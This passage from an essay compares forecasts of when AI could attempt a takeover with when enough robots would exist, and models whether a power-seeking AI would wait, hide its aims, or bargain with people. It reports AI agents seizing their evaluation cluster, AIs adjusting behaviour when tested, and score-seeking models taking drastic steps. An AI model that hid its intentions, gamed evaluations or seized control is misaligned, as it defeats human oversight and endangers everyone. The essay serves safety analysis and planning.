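Few people forecast A itself. Most published forecasts give the date when AI will be able to do certain jobs, usually inside an AI company. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, has long forecast the arrival of the automated coder, an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

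Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's dates became slightly earlier in August. They had been working from METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a task an automated coder would have to be able to complete. They therefore added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers.

A much bigger change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI's own contribution speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately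 slows development. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their separate methods put the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of the methods use recent data from Anthropic or staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and quotes Eli Lifland, whose median moved from about 2030 to 2027. Comparing these forecasts with robot dates to the nearest year makes little sense if one report can move a forecast by three years.

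Some forecasters expect much slower progress. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports two estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%, and Ege Erdil at about 20%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the short forecasts do not fit how AI performs at work. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of real tasks that its AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implied. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has published less detail, while METR's estimate is about Anthropic, so both could be right. One company's AI could be enough for a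 takeover, so Naam's evidence counts more against rapid progress across the industry than against an early A.

All these milestones are imperfect stand-ins for A. An automated coder might be very bad at deceiving a government, in which case A would come later. But an AI that was exceptionally good at hacking and persuasion might be able to attempt a takeover before it could do every office job.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, is unusual in forecasting takeover itself. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he defines takeover as AI systems being in control as people are now, with anyone who tried to stop them as ineffective as one person against the US military. He thinks there is a high risk of this within three years, and that building AI as quickly and easily as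 possible would make the chance of takeover roughly 50%. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he puts the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%.

Christiano also gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. The 10% allows for some precautions, so dividing it by a third would not give his chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. He admits he has no quantitative model or set of similar past events to base a number on. His figures are therefore an informed opinion about A, which may be more useful than a precise forecast of something else.

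### A fast case and a slow case

Suppose robots become capable at the start of 2029, makers build 50,000 of them in the first year, and AI systems need 8 million, as in the earlier illustrative estimate. If output doubles every six months, S is early 2033. If it doubles every year, S is 2036. The 2029 date is optimistic, since the fast case for two-hour repairs gave early 2031.

In the fast case, an AI could attempt a takeover from the start of 2030, three to six years before the robots are ready. In the slow case, it could not attempt one until 2050, 14 to 17 years after the robots are ready.

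Forecasters also take seriously dates earlier than the fast case. If A were the end of 2028, robot makers would have to build 8 million robots in the next two years for S to come first. From the current rate of 64,000 a year, output would have to double about every 2.6 months. The fastest of the wartime industries, American synthetic rubber, doubled about every five and a half months. If Lifland and colleagues are roughly right and A comes soon after their milestones, AI will almost certainly be ready before the robots are.

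2050 is an assumption, but it is compatible with Erdil's forecast, since a median of 2040 leaves half the probability for later years. If A were 2040, the robots would still be ready four to seven years earlier. But this order depends on the optimistic robot dates. In his debate with Cotra, Lee gives a median of fifty years from now for self-sufficient AI, and he thinks it might never arrive. If he is right, even an AI that could attempt a takeover in 2050 would depend on people for another quarter of a century.

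So far the calculation treats the dates as independent, but an AI that could take power in 2030 would probably have sped up robotics first, making S earlier. Even so, if robots were capable by the start of 2028 and output doubled every six months, there would not be 8 million robots until early 2032. In the slow case, whatever delays AI might also delay robots, for example if more training data stopped producing better models.

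Still, the dates can be far apart. Erdil expects AI to be able to control robots well enough in 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed, yet his median for full automation is 2040. Folding laundry is much easier than repairing a substation, but his forecasts show that it is consistent to expect useful robots soon and full automation much later.

### When faster robots would change the takeover date

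The table gives the effect of faster progress in robotics on the two cases.

| | AI could attempt a takeover in 2030 | AI could attempt a takeover in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots needed before taking power** | Moves the takeover date. The earliest is 2033 to 2036, and every year saved on robots brings it a year closer, until it reaches 2030. | Changes nothing. Enough robots exist by 2036 at the latest. |
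| **Robots needed only afterwards** | Changes only what follows. Takeover could come in 2030, and faster robots shorten the three to six years in which the AI still needs people. | Changes nothing. The AI could do without people from the first day. |

Faster robotics changes the takeover date in only one cell, where AI is early and needs robots first. AI systems would need robots first if they could not win over enough people and had to defeat the rest with machines. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, describes a version of this to 80,000 Hours in which the United States and China each build a vast robot army to compete with the other, and the armies then seize power. The AI systems would not have to build the robots or ask for them.

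An army might need fewer robots than a whole workforce. If a million were enough, the same assumptions would put S between late 2031 and mid-2033. Governments that believed they were in an arms race might also pay for robots that no factory owner would buy, so military production could grow faster than commercial production.

If AI is early and needs robots only after takeover, faster robots could still matter a great deal to people. Rodriguez reports that Kokotajlo expects the default path to end in human extinction, because superintelligent AI could pursue its goals better without people. On that view, people are safer while the AI needs their labour, so faster robots could bring extinction forward by years even though the takeover date would stay at 2030.

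The table also depends on what counts as the date of a takeover. Thezvi distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, from a visible takeover, when AI systems are clearly in charge. An AI might pass the point of no return in 2030 by gaining control of a few companies and officials, then rule openly only after it had robots. Two people who agreed on this sequence of events could still put the takeover in different rows. The point of no return matters more to anyone trying to prevent a takeover.

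Robots might also bring A itself forward in the 2050 column. Christiano counts drones and robots among the advantages AI could have over people. If AI already controlled millions of machines by 2036, a takeover might require less skill at persuasion, and a less capable system could attempt it before 2050. This depends on how the machines' owners secure them as well as on how many there are.

### Would an AI wait for robots?

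An AI that could take power but had no robots might wait, since it would only have to behave well while people built the robots it needed. Firms would build them for profit, and governments would build them because they feared their rivals. Kokotajlo thinks whoever first built a robot economy run by superintelligence would gain unprecedented economic and military advantages.

Waiting has risks, and a simple model shows how much they matter. Suppose q is the chance each year that the AI loses its opportunity, and n is the number of years until there are enough robots. An AI that cares only about taking power would wait if:

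(1 − q)ⁿ × chance of success with robots > chance of success now

The table assumes that robots would give the AI a 90% chance of a successful takeover. It shows how high the AI's chance must be now for acting immediately to be better than waiting for robots.

| Yearly risk of losing the opportunity | Three-year wait | Six-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 66% |
| 20% | 46% | 24% |
| 50% | 11% | 1% |

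At a yearly risk of 20%, an AI with a 40% chance of success now would wait three years for robots but not six. Faster robotics could therefore postpone an attempt by making the wait short enough to be worthwhile, but the attempt would then be more likely to succeed.

The yearly risk is probably high for any single model, because developers replace models quickly. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in under twelve weeks. At that pace, 13 to 26 newer versions would appear during a wait of three to six years. A newer model might have different aims, and developers might by then have better ways to detect a dangerous model.

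The best reply is that the newer models might have the same aims. Their developers would train them in similar ways, and an old model that did much of the research could try to influence the training of its successors. A line of models could then wait, even though no single one lasted. But their aims would have to stay the same through many rounds of retraining. Thezvi expects AI researchers that build their own successors to produce increasingly misaligned systems, whose aims differ more and more from what people want. The same drift could make a new model's aims differ from the old one's.

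People could also discover the AI's aims while it waited. Christiano points out in Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, that AI systems can already notice when someone is testing them, and that they adjust their behaviour. A waiting AI would also have little to hide except its intentions, since it would be doing useful work and people would be building the robots anyway. This would make its aims harder to detect than during an active plot, but six years would give safety researchers many chances to improve their tests.

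A rival AI is another reason to hurry. It would also lack robots and so have the same reason to wait, but neither AI could be sure that the other would. The two might find it easier to cooperate if the rival were a stolen copy. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the trained model itself. But the two copies might equally end up with different aims after each country had trained its copy further.

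All of this assumes that the AI makes a plan. Christiano is worried about a less deliberate route to takeover, in which models learn to want high scores and take increasingly drastic steps to get them. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster that ran their evaluation. He thinks a takeover attempt would follow almost the same course, except that the agents would also treat people as obstacles to overcome and aim for complete control.

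Agents like these would have had no reason to look up how many robots existed. A more capable system might seize control in pursuit of a score and only afterwards find that it needed repair crews. Thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes milder outcomes. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control, it might decide the risks were too great, or people might notice before the damage was irreversible.

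Waiting therefore makes most sense for patient AI systems whose aims stay the same from one version to the next. A lack of robots might not deter a less patient system from attempting a takeover, although it could make the attempt fail.

### What people could do with the time

If an AI took power in 2030 without robots, it would need human labour for at least three to six years. If it waited for robots instead, people would have those years to find out what it wanted. In both cases, the AI's dependence on human labour gives people time and perhaps some bargaining power.

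The bargaining could work in a fairly ordinary way. Workers could refuse to maintain the data centres, or a government could offer the AI secure computing power and a promise not to delete it, in return for openness about its aims. An AI that cared about more than total control might accept if:

value of the deal × chance that people keep it > chance of a successful takeover

The deal's value here is measured as a fraction of what the AI would get from full control. If its best chance of a takeover is 24%, as in the six-year wait at a yearly risk of 20%, and it thinks people are 50% likely to keep their word, it would accept a deal worth more than 48% of full control. Once it had the robots and a 90% chance of success, it would accept a deal only if it trusted people almost completely and they gave up nearly everything. People would therefore have the most bargaining power before the robots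 arrived, although they might also be least convinced then that they needed to bargain.

Gibbs reports Christiano's main objection to relying on such power. An AI could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the AI could confuse the public about whether AI was out of control or whether a government or technology company was abusing it. Workers would then find it very hard to organise a strike.

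Governments could settle some of this in advance, for example by deciding which data centres crews should disconnect, who may give the order and what evidence they need. That would leave less to argue about during a crisis, though the AI's allies could still oppose the rules before anyone used them or challenge the evidence afterwards.

People would also depend on the AI. If hospitals, banks and food deliveries ran on it, disconnecting the data centres would hurt people as well, and the side that could last longer would have more leverage. Making sure essential services could run without AI would strengthen people's position, though it would cost money every year and seem wasteful as long as nothing went wrong.

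A government could gain more time by slowing robot production, at an economic cost. In the fast case, if output doubled every two years instead of every year, the number of robots would reach 8 million in late 2041, five years later than otherwise.

Even a long delay helps only if people are free to act during it. Christiano told Patel that a stolen superintelligence could leave American companies unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He wants them to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. If he is right, competition between countries could use up much of the time that the lack of robots provides.

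People's bargaining power would also matter less if AI systems treated them well regardless of it. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how well future AI will treat people, and about how much it matters that current AI mostly seems quite nice. An AI that still needs people could behave well out of either goodwill or patient self-interest, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act once it no longer needed them.

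### Which assumption changes the answer most

In the table's base case, an AI could attempt a takeover in 2030, robots become capable in 2029, and robot production starts at 50,000 a year and doubles yearly until there are 8 million robots. On these assumptions, the AI is ready 6.3 years before the number of robots reaches 8 million. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Low value | Result | High value | Result | Difference |
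|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When AI could attempt a takeover | 2028 | AI first by 8.3 years | 2050 | Robots first by 13.7 years | 22 years |
| When robots become capable | 2029 | AI first by 6.3 years | End of 2043 | AI first by 21.3 years | 15 years |
| How fast output doubles | Every six months | AI first by 3.2 years | Every two years | AI first by 11.7 years | 8.5 years |
| How many robots it takes | 0.8 million | AI first by 3.1 years | 61 million | AI first by 9.3 years | 6.2 years |

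The date of a takeover-capable AI changes the gap between the two timelines most, and it is the only one of the four that reverses their order. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast will be fairly certain of that date, so their largest remaining uncertainty will be the robots' capability date.

But the size of the gap affects the takeover date only if robots must come first. On the starting assumptions, the earliest takeover is 2036 if they must and 2030 if AI systems can take power through people. The last three rows have no effect on the 2030 date. A forecaster should therefore settle whether takeover requires robots before studying gear factories and doubling rates. Within a few years, the amount of control over weapons and essential services that governments have given to AI may partly settle that question.
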